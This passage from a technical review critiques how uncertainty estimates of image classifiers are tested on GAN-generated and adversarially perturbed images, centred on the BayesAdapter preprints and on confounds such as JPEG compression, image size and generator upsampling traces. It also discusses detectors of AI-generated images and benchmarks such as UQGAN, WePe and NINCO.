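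In the 2021 manuscript, regularisation lowered the mean-field model's accuracy only slightly, from 97.10% to 96.82% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.45% to 76.26% on ImageNet. The parameter-sharing ensemble's accuracy fell by about as much, but its loss on CIFAR-10 test images rose from 0.094 to 0.117, so its predicted probabilities worsened more than its accuracy did.

### The threshold that cannot bind

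The earlier version includes an ablation, a test that varies one setting while keeping the others fixed. For the threshold on CIFAR-10, it gives these results:

| Threshold | AP, SNGAN | AP, PGD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.910 | 0.915 | 96.93% |
| 0.50 | 0.981 | 0.948 | 96.70% |
| 0.75 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 96.82% |
| 1.00 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 96.74% |
| 1.50 | 0.988 | 0.944 | 96.79% |

Deng and colleagues infer that values from 0.75 to 1.0 are good choices. But to save time during training, they estimate mutual information from only two weight samples, so the estimate can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. It reaches this maximum when one sample puts all its probability on one class and the other puts all of it on another. The average prediction is then split evenly between the two classes and has an entropy of ln 2, while the individual predictions have zero entropy.

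If the logarithms are natural, a threshold of 0.75 never takes effect, so the bottom three rows of the table describe the same training objective. If they are base 2, the maximum is 1 bit, so at least the last two rows describe the same objective. Either way, the drop in the PGD score from 0.991 to 0.944 must come from random differences between training runs or some other change, not from the threshold. This drop is much larger than the ±0.003 reported for the main result, which makes the apparent optimum around 0.75 to 1.0 unconvincing. The lower scores at 0.25 and 0.50 could be real effects, since the threshold does apply there. The clearest case is the SNGAN score of 0.910 at 0.25, because the runs at 1.00 and 1.50 differ by only 0.006 on SNGAN. However, the PGD score at 0.50 is no lower than the one at 1.50, where the threshold has no effect.

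The reason for choosing 0.75 has a related problem, because a value seen with 20 samples is a poor guide to where a limit for two samples should be. The model uses 20 samples at test time, and mutual information can then go much higher than with two. Suppose that for some fake CIFAR-10 image, each weight sample confidently predicts one of the ten classes at random. Two samples would disagree nine times out of ten, giving an average mutual information of 0.62 nats, which is below the threshold. Twenty samples would give about 2.1 nats. In practice, the regulariser probably just rewards maximum disagreement, which is why it separates the images well.

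### What the regularised scores measure

A regularised model is trained on examples of both kinds of problem before the test. The connection is direct for the GAN images, because the model trains on 1,000 SNGAN or BigGAN images marked as suspect and is then tested on more images from the same generator. Deng and colleagues describe the goal as high uncertainty on unseen images with "similar fingerprints". The model learns much the same thing as a network trained to tell real images from fakes, but expresses the result as mutual information instead of an extra output.

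None of the competing methods received these extra images, so the comparison doesn't show whether the Bayesian posterior contributes anything. A fairer comparison would include a single network trained to give high entropy on the same noisy and generated images, or one with an ordinary real-or-fake classifier attached. If either also scored 0.99, the high score would be due to the training images.

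Deng and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation may move the learned posterior away from the one that the prior implies, and they call it "biased yet meaningful". They defend the regulariser by arguing, reasonably, that the usual prior on weights may not express a sensible belief for deep networks anyway. With the regulariser, however, high uncertainty on a BigGAN image no longer follows from how little information the training photographs provide about it, because the model was explicitly trained to produce that uncertainty.

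The PGD result is more impressive because training used random noise and never an attack. The model's response to noise carries over, at least in part, to PGD's optimised perturbations. As with LiBRe, though, the model may be reacting to any noise, harmless or not, and the attack was not designed to keep mutual information low.

The scores show that a classifier can learn from as few as 1,000 fakes to assign higher mutual information to fake images, with only a slight loss of accuracy. This could be useful when the likely source of fakes is known in advance.

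Deng and colleagues tested the regularised CIFAR-10 model on 10,000 images from PGGAN, a generator it had not trained on, to see whether the learned uncertainty carries over to new sources. It scored 0.932, while the other methods scored between 0.789 and 0.803. Regularisation closed 65% of the gap between the unregularised model's score and a perfect one, a smaller improvement than the 97% it closed on SNGAN. PGGAN is still a GAN trained on photographs, so its images may share some of SNGAN's faults.

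On the transferred FGSM images, the regularised model had an AP of 0.882, compared with 0.019 for the unregularised model, 0.027 for MC dropout, 0.125 for the Laplace approximation and 0.202 for the variational network trained from scratch. If the negatives were the 50,000 validation photographs, 0.202 is about ten times the chance level. But a detector could score 0.202 and still miss most of the attacks, by ranking about 190 of the 1,000 attacked images at the very top and the rest at the very bottom.

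### Faces and DeepFakes

The preprints include a third setting, face recognition, with a MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. The fakes are faces that three face-manipulation programs, DeepFakes, FaceSwap and Face2Face, have swapped or altered. Version 4 reports scores for seven sets of real faces, and their ranges are:

| Method | PGD images | Manipulated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 0.191–0.211 | 0.375–0.519 |
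| MC dropout | 0.946–0.965 | 0.664–0.874 |
| BayesAdapter, mean-field | 0.212–0.242 | 0.441–0.788 |
| BayesAdapter, parameter-sharing | 0.667–0.939 | 0.504–0.899 |
| Regularised, mean-field | 0.981–0.999 | 0.986–0.999 |
| Regularised, parameter-sharing | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 |

MAP's PGD scores are below 0.307, the lowest average precision possible with equal numbers of real and attacked faces, so the numbers can't have been equal. A score of 0.191 is possible only with roughly two or more real images for each attacked one, so the chance score is about a third or lower. The scores in this table are therefore not comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

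MC dropout does very well on PGD images of faces, after getting the lowest possible score on CIFAR-10 and close to it on ImageNet. Deng and colleagues suspect that the position of the dropout matters, but they did not test this. The face network has dropout just before the last layer, whereas the other two have it inside their repeated blocks. The paper also describes unregularised BayesAdapter as about as unsatisfactory as MAP. That is true of the mean-field version on PGD images, but not of the parameter-sharing version, which reached 0.939 on one set of faces. Bayesian methods without special training can evidently detect some PGD attacks, even when mutual information is the uncertainty score.

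The regularised models have the same advantage as before, because they trained on 1,000 images from the three programs that made the fake test images. Their training noise was weaker this time, at a quarter of the attack's budget, but they still detected almost every PGD image. This is some evidence that the noise doesn't need to match the attack exactly.

Face recognition is also an awkward test of uncertainty because the real test faces are *open-set*, meaning that they can belong to people who were not in the training data. The network recognises faces by comparing features, but Deng and colleagues compute uncertainty from the final layer, which assigns each face to someone in the training set and is therefore always wrong about a new person. A classifier with ideal uncertainty would be unsure about real faces of new people too, so a near-perfect AP mainly shows that the regularised model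 treats altered images differently from real ones.

### From preprint to published paper

The benchmark became less prominent as BayesAdapter developed. On the project page for the early version, Deng and colleagues present uncertainty regularisation as a way to calibrate the model's uncertainty with little overhead. In the preprint, they propose the tests on PGD and GAN-generated images as a "new evaluation standard". They objected that earlier work had used impractical OOD data.

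The 2021 manuscript still has a section evaluating the uncertainty estimates of variational networks. In that section, Deng and colleagues moved the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores from a table to a bar chart, which makes it harder to notice that so many of them equal the floor. They also added a test with SVHN house numbers.

The AP scores exist only in the preprints. The paper published at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 contains neither the PGD, SNGAN and BigGAN tests nor the regulariser, even in its appendices. The number of authors fell from five to two, and the published abstract no longer mentions a problem with the uncertainty of variational networks. Deng and colleagues give no reason for the change.

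In the published paper, Deng and colleagues test uncertainty by measuring calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and confident errors on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For the mixture, they count every prediction on an SVHN house number as wrong and plot the error rate among predictions above each confidence level. The parameter-sharing version made fewer confident errors than the other methods, including a deep ensemble. The mixture test uses the maximum probability instead of mutual information and doesn't produce a ranking score, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier results.

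LiBRe is the benchmark's nearest successor. It has the same lead author and, according to the README, applies the same fine-tuning approach to adversarial images. It keeps the ImageNet attack budget and the training on uniform noise, but replaces mutual information with feature variance and AP with AUROC. Because AUROC does not depend on prevalence, readers can interpret a low LiBRe score without working out the size of the test set.

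## Pitfalls of generated images as test data

Generated images can differ from photographs in ways unrelated to their content. The generator causes some of these differences, and the experimenter causes others, for example by saving the two kinds of image in different formats. An uncertainty score that responds to such a difference can get a very high or very low average precision (AP) regardless of whether the classifier recognises what is in the image. Most of the evidence comes from research on detectors, which are networks trained to separate fakes from photographs, but the same differences can affect an uncertainty test.

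### File format and image size

ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files. JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off fine detail in each block, which leaves faint traces. Generators output raw pixel values, which researchers usually save as lossless PNG files. A detector can therefore tell the photographs from the generated images by JPEG traces alone.

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt and colleagues (2024) listed six datasets for training detectors of generated images. In all six, the real photographs are mostly or entirely JPEGs, while the fakes are uncompressed. They experimented with one of these datasets, GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with fakes from eight generators, including BigGAN. When they compressed the fakes as JPEGs, even at a quality of 95 out of 100, detectors trained on GenImage began to label them as real.

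Compression might have destroyed the generator's own traces, so they ran another test using only real photographs of faces. A detector trained on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, correctly labelled 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs as real, rising to 94.8% after JPEG compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. A real photograph has no generator traces to destroy, so the detector must have been treating JPEG traces as a sign that an image is real.

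Image size causes a similar problem. The BigGAN images in GenImage are 128 pixels wide, while a typical ImageNet photograph is about 450. Resizing both for a network that takes images 224 pixels wide means enlarging the fakes by three quarters and shrinking the photographs by half. The enlarged fakes are smoother because they contain no detail finer than their original pixels. Grommelt and colleagues found that a detector trained on BigGAN images classified most photographs correctly but did worse on very small ones, with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

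The remedy is to process real and generated images identically. Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs saved at JPEG quality 96, compressed the generated images once at the same quality, and matched the image sizes. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average accuracy across GenImage's generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%. Accuracy fell by about 7 points for a detector trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, which produces images of the same size, probably because the earlier score had depended partly on size.

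Compressing all the images just before the test is simpler but less exact, because the photographs are then JPEG-compressed twice and the fakes once. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compresses only GenImage's fakes, at a quality close to that of the photographs. It also tests on fakes generated from written descriptions of real photographs, so that the two sets have similar content. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs.

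How images are processed can matter more than the choice of method. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested a score that needs no training on fakes. It measures how much an image changes when Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses and reconstructs it. For BigGAN, AUROC was 0.911 when they resized every image to 512 pixels and 0.528 when they kept the original sizes. For Midjourney, it was 0.834 with resizing and 0.989 without. They used only 100 fakes per generator, so small differences mean little, but BigGAN's drop to near chance is far too large to be noise.

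These confounds probably matter more for BigGAN than for SNGAN, whose CIFAR-10 fakes are already the same size as the real images. A useful control for BigGAN would be to shrink the real photographs to the generator's output size, enlarge them again, and measure how much their uncertainty changes. If the change is about as large as the gap in uncertainty between photographs and fakes, the benchmark mostly measures resolution.

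### Traces from upsampling

Matching the files doesn't remove the traces the generator itself leaves. A generator starts with a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in several steps into a full image. A common way to double the size is *transposed convolution*, which inserts zeros between the values and then applies a small learned filter to fill the gaps.

Inserting zeros adds its own pattern. A flat row of values 5, 5, 5 becomes the stripes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0. If the filter has three weights, $a$, $b$ and $c$, it turns each 5 into $5b$ and each zero into $5(a+c)$, so the stripes vanish only if $b = a + c$. Weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 give a flat row again, but 0.5, 1 and 0.4 leave stripes of 5 and 4.5.

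The general rule uses the Fourier transform, which describes a row of pixels as a sum of waves. If a row of $N$ values has Fourier coefficients $X_k$, the row with zeros inserted has coefficients

$$Y_k = X_{k \bmod N}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 2N-1$$

The whole spectrum therefore appears twice, with the second copy centred on the highest frequency the larger row can represent. A low-pass filter would remove this copy, but as *Explicit Use of Fourier Spectrum in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) points out, training is not guaranteed to produce one.

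*Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) compared the average spectra of real faces with those of faces from four GANs that use transposed convolution, and found strong distortions in the fakes. According to the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026), the same study used these distortions to detect fakes by reducing each image's spectrum to a single curve and training a classifier on the curves.

Other generators enlarge the grid by copying or interpolating neighbouring values before they apply the filter. Copying turns the flat row into 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which has no stripes to remove. It weakens the high-frequency copy but doesn't eliminate it. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) reports that BigGAN uses copying or interpolation, while one version of SNGAN uses transposed convolution, so the two generators in the BayesAdapter tests may leave different traces.

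*On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) concludes that upsampling in the generator cannot alone account for the differences between real and generated spectra. It found that interpolation biases a generator towards too little fine detail, and that an extra training penalty on the spectrum removes the peak that zero insertion causes. A discriminator that used the spectrum greatly reduced the differences, so they arise partly because ordinary discriminators fail to penalise them.

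### Detectors on generators they have not seen

If all generators left the same traces, a detector trained on one would work on the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tested this with ProGAN, called PGGAN in the BayesAdapter preprints. They trained a ResNet-50 on 720,000 images, half real and half from ProGAN, and tested it on images from eleven generators. In one version, they randomly blurred and JPEG-compressed training images so that the detector couldn't rely on the finest detail.

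| Test images | AP, no blur or JPEG in training | AP, blur and JPEG in training |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| BigGAN | 0.722 | 0.882 |
| GauGAN | 0.670 | 0.981 |
| SAN (sharpens small photographs) | 0.936 | 0.639 |
| DeepFake (swaps faces) | 0.982 | 0.663 |

Wang and colleagues wrongly state that AP is not sensitive to the proportion of fakes, but they used equal numbers of real and fake images, so chance is 0.5 throughout. BigGAN is one of the harder GANs for this detector, which fits their finding that the average spectra of BigGAN images show relatively few periodic patterns. A replication, *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot...for now* (2021), got almost the same AP for BigGAN (0.870 against 0.877) when both studies trained on 16 kinds of object.

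Detectors trained on ProGAN images gave encouraging results on other GANs in 2019, but that success doesn't extend to diffusion models. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (2024) tested the same type of detector and reported an AP of 0.849 on BigGAN images, 0.631 on images from the diffusion model ADM, and 0.612 on images from DiT, a later diffusion model.

A network that scores well on fakes may have learned the traces of one family of generators. Testing it on images from a held-out generator, one that supplied no training images and preferably belongs to another family, controls for this. BayesAdapter's held-out test used another GAN, so its good score is little evidence of how it would perform on other kinds of generator. Khan and colleagues note that none of the earlier synthetic-image benchmarks they reviewed had a protocol for holding out a generator.

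Experimenters can also try to remove the traces. Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues isolated the noise in each image and filtered it so that neighbouring pixels were no longer correlated (*Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*, 2026). A detector trained on this filtered noise did 12.6% better on average on images from unseen generators than one trained on the original images. Training on the original images apparently encouraged the detector to learn fingerprints of particular generators.

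A classifier that never trained on fakes may be uncertain about them because they show malformed objects or because they contain faint patterns. Blurring the photographs and fakes equally would help to distinguish these causes, because a slight blur removes most fine patterns but leaves malformations such as a dog's fifth leg.

### Training on generated outliers

Some methods train the classifier on generated images to improve its uncertainty estimates. This can help, but it changes what a test on generated images measures. *UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) is a useful comparison with BayesAdapter because it trains on generated images and tests on natural ones.

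Their classifier has a separate output for each class that estimates whether the image belongs to that class. For the class "cat", the negative examples are real images of other classes and generated images that resemble cats but aren't quite cats. The generator is rewarded for producing images that are close to the real ones but that the classifier rejects. The generator works on the compressed codes of an autoencoder instead of pixels, which makes it less likely to produce adversarial noise.

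In one experiment, Oberdiek and colleagues trained on five CIFAR-10 classes. The unfamiliar test images showed the other five classes, LSUN scenes, house numbers, clothing and handwritten digits.

| Method | Extra training images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | none | 0.73 |
| Deep ensemble | none | 0.74 |
| MC dropout | none | 0.78 |
| UQGAN | generated | 0.86 |
| UQGAN with MC dropout | generated | 0.90 |
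| Entropy "oracle" | from the unfamiliar datasets in the test | 0.95 |

The oracle is an ordinary network trained to have high entropy on images from the same unfamiliar datasets that appear in the test. The top and bottom rows use the same uncertainty score, but this training raises AUROC from 0.73 to 0.95. UQGAN gets much of this improvement without training on those datasets, which is good evidence that what the classifier learned from its generated images generalizes.

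AP would have shown little of the difference. With the unfamiliar images as positives, the area under the precision-recall curve rose only from 0.962 to 0.996. More than 90% of the test images were unfamiliar, so even a random ranking would have scored above 0.9.

The regularised BayesAdapter model is comparable to the oracle, since its training and test fakes come from the same generator. The oracles of Oberdiek and colleagues are not strictly an upper bound, although the paper describes them as one. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, UQGAN with dropout had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the entropy oracle.

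### Copies and selected samples

A generator can also reproduce its training photographs almost exactly. If the classifier trained on the same photographs, it should be more confident about the copies than about test photographs it has never seen. Low uncertainty is correct for these copies, but the test counts each one as a miss. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 fakes are near-copies and rank below all 10,000 test photographs in uncertainty, while the other 9,000 rank above them. AP is then 0.95 and AUROC 0.90, although the classifier has made no mistake.

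Near-copies within the generated set cause a different problem. If the generator produces ten slight variations of each of 1,000 images, the test has 10,000 positives but not much more information than one with 1,000, and the usual estimates of sampling error will be too small. For both problems, experimenters can search for each fake's nearest neighbours among the training photographs and the other fakes, remove the near-copies, and report how many they removed. They should run the search on features from a network other than the classifier under test, because otherwise the choice of which images to remove may depend on how that classifier represents them.

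Selecting fakes by quality changes the difficulty more directly. In an earlier example, 12.7% of the fakes were malformed, and a classifier that was uncertain only about those had an AP of 0.62. Removing the malformed fakes lowers its AP to 0.50. Keeping only the malformed fakes, with enough photographs to balance them, raises it to 1.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this effect for BigGAN. When they sorted its images by their detector's output, those it scored as more fake tended to have more visible faults. The correlation was weak, and they did not see it for most other generators. They also point out that someone trying to deceive a detector needs only one good fake and can choose it by hand, so an average over random samples may overstate how well the detector would work against that person.

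### Generators since 2018

SNGAN and BigGAN are now eight years old, and results on them poorly predict results on current generators. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained all their detectors except DDA on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early text-to-image model. For DDA, they used the published weights. They tested the detectors on GenImage and on four collections of real and fake images from social media and forums.

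| Detector | Accuracy on GenImage | Accuracy on web images |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | 0.838 | 0.560 |
| OMAT | 0.946 | 0.636 |
| DDA | 0.890 | 0.850 |
| DINOv2 with a linear layer | 0.852 | 0.636 |
| DINOv3 with a linear layer | 0.964 | 0.940 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. NPR and OMAT are specialised detectors that do well on the benchmark and poorly outside it. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are general-purpose vision networks trained without labels, and here only the linear layer on top of them was trained to separate real images from fake ones. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports a similar drop, with most existing detectors scoring 46% to 75% on images from the web, and calls GenImage nearly saturated.

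The generators' release dates also affect detection results. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested detectors on 33 generators, 14 of which appeared after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. Its own detector had a mean AUROC of 0.961 on all 33 and 0.934 on the 14 newest, while a competitor based on DINO features had 0.915 and 0.856.

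Older detectors can still find pixel traces in new images. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) used a test set that separates pixel artefacts from semantic ones (faults in what the image shows). On images from GPT-4o, the detector NPR scored 96.6 on the pixel subset and 50.0 on the semantic one. Its high pixel score therefore does not measure its ability to recognise malformed objects.

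These results are all for trained detectors. An uncertainty test on generated images should include at least a diffusion model and a recent generator, with a separate score for each. Zhou and Wang call pooled scores for training-free detectors close to meaningless. One of their detectors had an overall AUROC of 0.692, but its AUROC for individual generators ranged from 0.408 to 0.931.

### Uncertainty in a feature space

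*Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* argues that uncertainty can work as a general detector of generated images, because a network trained on a huge number of natural images should have low epistemic uncertainty about them and higher uncertainty about images from any other source. Its method, WePe, uses DINOv2, which has no list of classes and no class probabilities.

WePe runs an image through DINOv2 to get its features, adds a small amount of random noise to the weights in the first 19 of the network's 24 blocks, and runs the image through again. If $f(x;\theta)$ is the list of features, scaled to length 1, and $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th noisy copy of the weights $\theta$, the uncertainty score is

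$$u(x) = 2 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x;\theta_k)\cdot f(x;\theta)$$

The dot product is 1 if the features don't change and smaller if they do. A value of 0.98 gives an uncertainty of 0.04, and a value of 0.90 gives 0.20. One noisy copy is enough for the main results, which compare ImageNet photographs with fakes from nine generators.

| Generator | Type | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 0.942 | 0.936 |
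| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.939 | 0.929 |
| RQ-Transformer | token-based | 0.935 | 0.915 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 0.922 | 0.903 |
| ADM | diffusion | 0.898 | 0.873 |
| MaskGIT | token-based | 0.896 | 0.863 |
| ADM with guidance | diffusion | 0.832 | 0.788 |
| LDM | diffusion | 0.785 | 0.735 |
| DiT | diffusion | 0.771 | 0.712 |

WePe achieves this without training on any fakes, so same-generator training can't explain it. Ordinary ImageNet classifier outputs were nearly useless on the same task, with a ResNet-18 averaging an AUROC of 0.489 for maximum probability and 0.518 for predictive entropy. A much larger classifier, ViT-L/16, reached 0.658 with entropy. These results are poor but close to chance, which makes the BayesAdapter result look even more unusual, since its single network ranked BigGAN images almost entirely below the photographs. However, the networks and generators differ.

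WePe probably does better for the same reason suggested for LiBRe's feature variance, which is that a classifier's last layer discards whatever doesn't help to choose a label. A generated dog with slightly wrong fur is still clearly a dog, so the class probabilities barely change, but training on images alone favors features that capture the fur. WePe did worse with networks trained to match images with text, with an AUROC of 0.848 for CLIP and 0.683 for BLIP, compared with 0.880 for DINOv2. The paper suggests that the features of these image-text networks focus more on meaning.

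Distance from real photographs in feature space barely distinguishes the fakes. Zhou and Wang measured each image's distance to its nearest neighbours among 1,000 real photographs, using a smaller version of DINOv2, and got an AUROC of only 0.568. The useful signal seems to be how easily the features change.

The theory behind WePe is weaker than its results. According to the paper's proof, training pushes the sensitivity of natural images towards zero, and sensitivity can't be negative, so generated images can't have less of it. The same would be true of any other set of images, and it doesn't imply a gap large enough for detection.

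A related method also shows that the direction of such scores can change. It adds noise to the image instead of the weights and again compares DINOv2 features. In Zhou and Wang's tests with moderate noise, it had an AUROC of 0.931 on BigGAN images but 0.408 on those from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose features were more stable than those of real photographs. The AUROC was above 0.5 for all seven generators with very weak noise, but below 0.5 for six of them with strong noise. Zhou and Wang didn't test WePe, which was stable over a range of noise levels in its own paper.

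One of WePe's robustness tests has the kind of confound that Grommelt and colleagues warn about. The test added noise to the fakes, to imitate an attacker trying to hide them, but not to the photographs. WePe's AUROC rose from 0.880 to 0.901, but part of that score may come from detecting the added noise.

WePe also gives high uncertainty to cartoons drawn by people. The paper rightly counts these as failures to detect AI-generated images, but the high uncertainty is arguably correct as a measure of unfamiliarity, since DINOv2 was trained mostly on photographs. WePe appears to measure how unusual an image is, and current generators happen to produce unusual images.

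The WePe paper acknowledges that the gap between real and generated images may shrink as generators improve. On pictures of bedrooms, WePe's AUROC was 0.953 for a GAN whose images had a Fréchet distance of 133 from real ones, measured with DINOv2 features, and 0.739 for ADM, whose distance was 18. A version of WePe trained on generated images raised the average AUROC on ImageNet from 0.880 to 0.956, but this result is hard to interpret for the same reason as those of UQGAN and BayesAdapter.

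WePe assumes that its vision network was trained only on natural images. Zhou and colleagues found that links to AI-image websites in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, increased rapidly from 2023, so newer networks have probably trained on many fakes. They think this training explains why DINOv3 is so much better than DINOv2 as the basis for a detector, although they ran no controlled experiment. If they are right, exposure to generated images helps a trained detector but undermines one that relies on those images being unfamiliar to the network.

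### Other test sets

Experimenters can choose images specifically to test whether a classifier recognises the limits of its knowledge. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues separate whether an image looks like the training data from whether it shows one of the training classes, two properties that ordinary GAN samples mix together. They call images *shifted* if they show a known class but look different from the training data, and *near-OOD* if they look similar but show none of the classes.

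Calibration error suits shifted images, which still have a correct label, while near-OOD images have none and need a ranking metric. An ordinary BigGAN sample could be shifted, near-OOD, or neither, as with a convincing image of a red fox.

Mukhoti and colleagues generate both near-OOD and shifted images. For the near-OOD images, they train a GAN (a BigGAN for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) with two extra terms in its objective. One keeps the output visually close to real images, and the other rewards high mutual information in an ensemble of classifiers. The ImageNet results look like patches of the original objects in the wrong order. For the shifted images, they train a network to change the appearance of photographs while keeping mutual information low.

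The near-OOD images were difficult even for strong models. An ensemble of five ViT-B/16 networks had an AUROC of 0.983 on photographs of textures, 0.951 on ImageNet-O (a set of natural images outside ImageNet's classes), and 0.881 on the generated near-OOD images. The shifted images caused severe overconfidence. A single ViT-B/16 had a calibration error of 3.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 26.2% on the shifted ones, compared with 18.6% for the worst of the standard corruptions.

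Image selection is also a concern. Mukhoti and colleagues kept only near-OOD images whose mutual information fell within set limits (0.2 to 0.6 for CIFAR-10). The lower limit removed images on which their ensemble confidently agreed, which an uncertainty score is most likely to miss, so the scores might have been even lower without it. An independent check, such as having people confirm that the images show no known object, would avoid using uncertainty to choose the images for an uncertainty test.

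Hand-checked natural images provide that confirmation. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO in 2023 from photographs that they checked individually to make sure none showed an ImageNet class. They had found that more than half the images in some popular OOD test sets contained an object from one of those classes. If half of the 10,000 positives in a balanced test show known objects and rank like ordinary photographs, a detector that ranks all the other positives first gets an AP of about 0.82 instead of 1.

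NINCO tests whether a classifier is uncertain about real objects it has never learned. This situation is common in practice, but GAN samples hardly cover it because a class-conditional GAN is trained to generate the known classes. NINCO's images are photographs, so they also contain no generator traces to detect, though the experimenter still has to match file formats and sizes.

The labour of checking natural images limits the size of natural test sets, while a generator can supply any number of images without anyone labelling them. An experimenter could also hold the class fixed, change BigGAN's truncation threshold in small steps, and plot how uncertainty responds, which isn't possible with a fixed collection of photographs. Because the method of Mukhoti and colleagues needs only the training set, researchers could use it in fields such as medical imaging, where suitable unfamiliar images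 may be hard to find. On their benchmarks, models that did well on generated near-OOD images generally also did well on natural ones, so the generated images may be good enough for comparing models even where they don't resemble anything in the real world.
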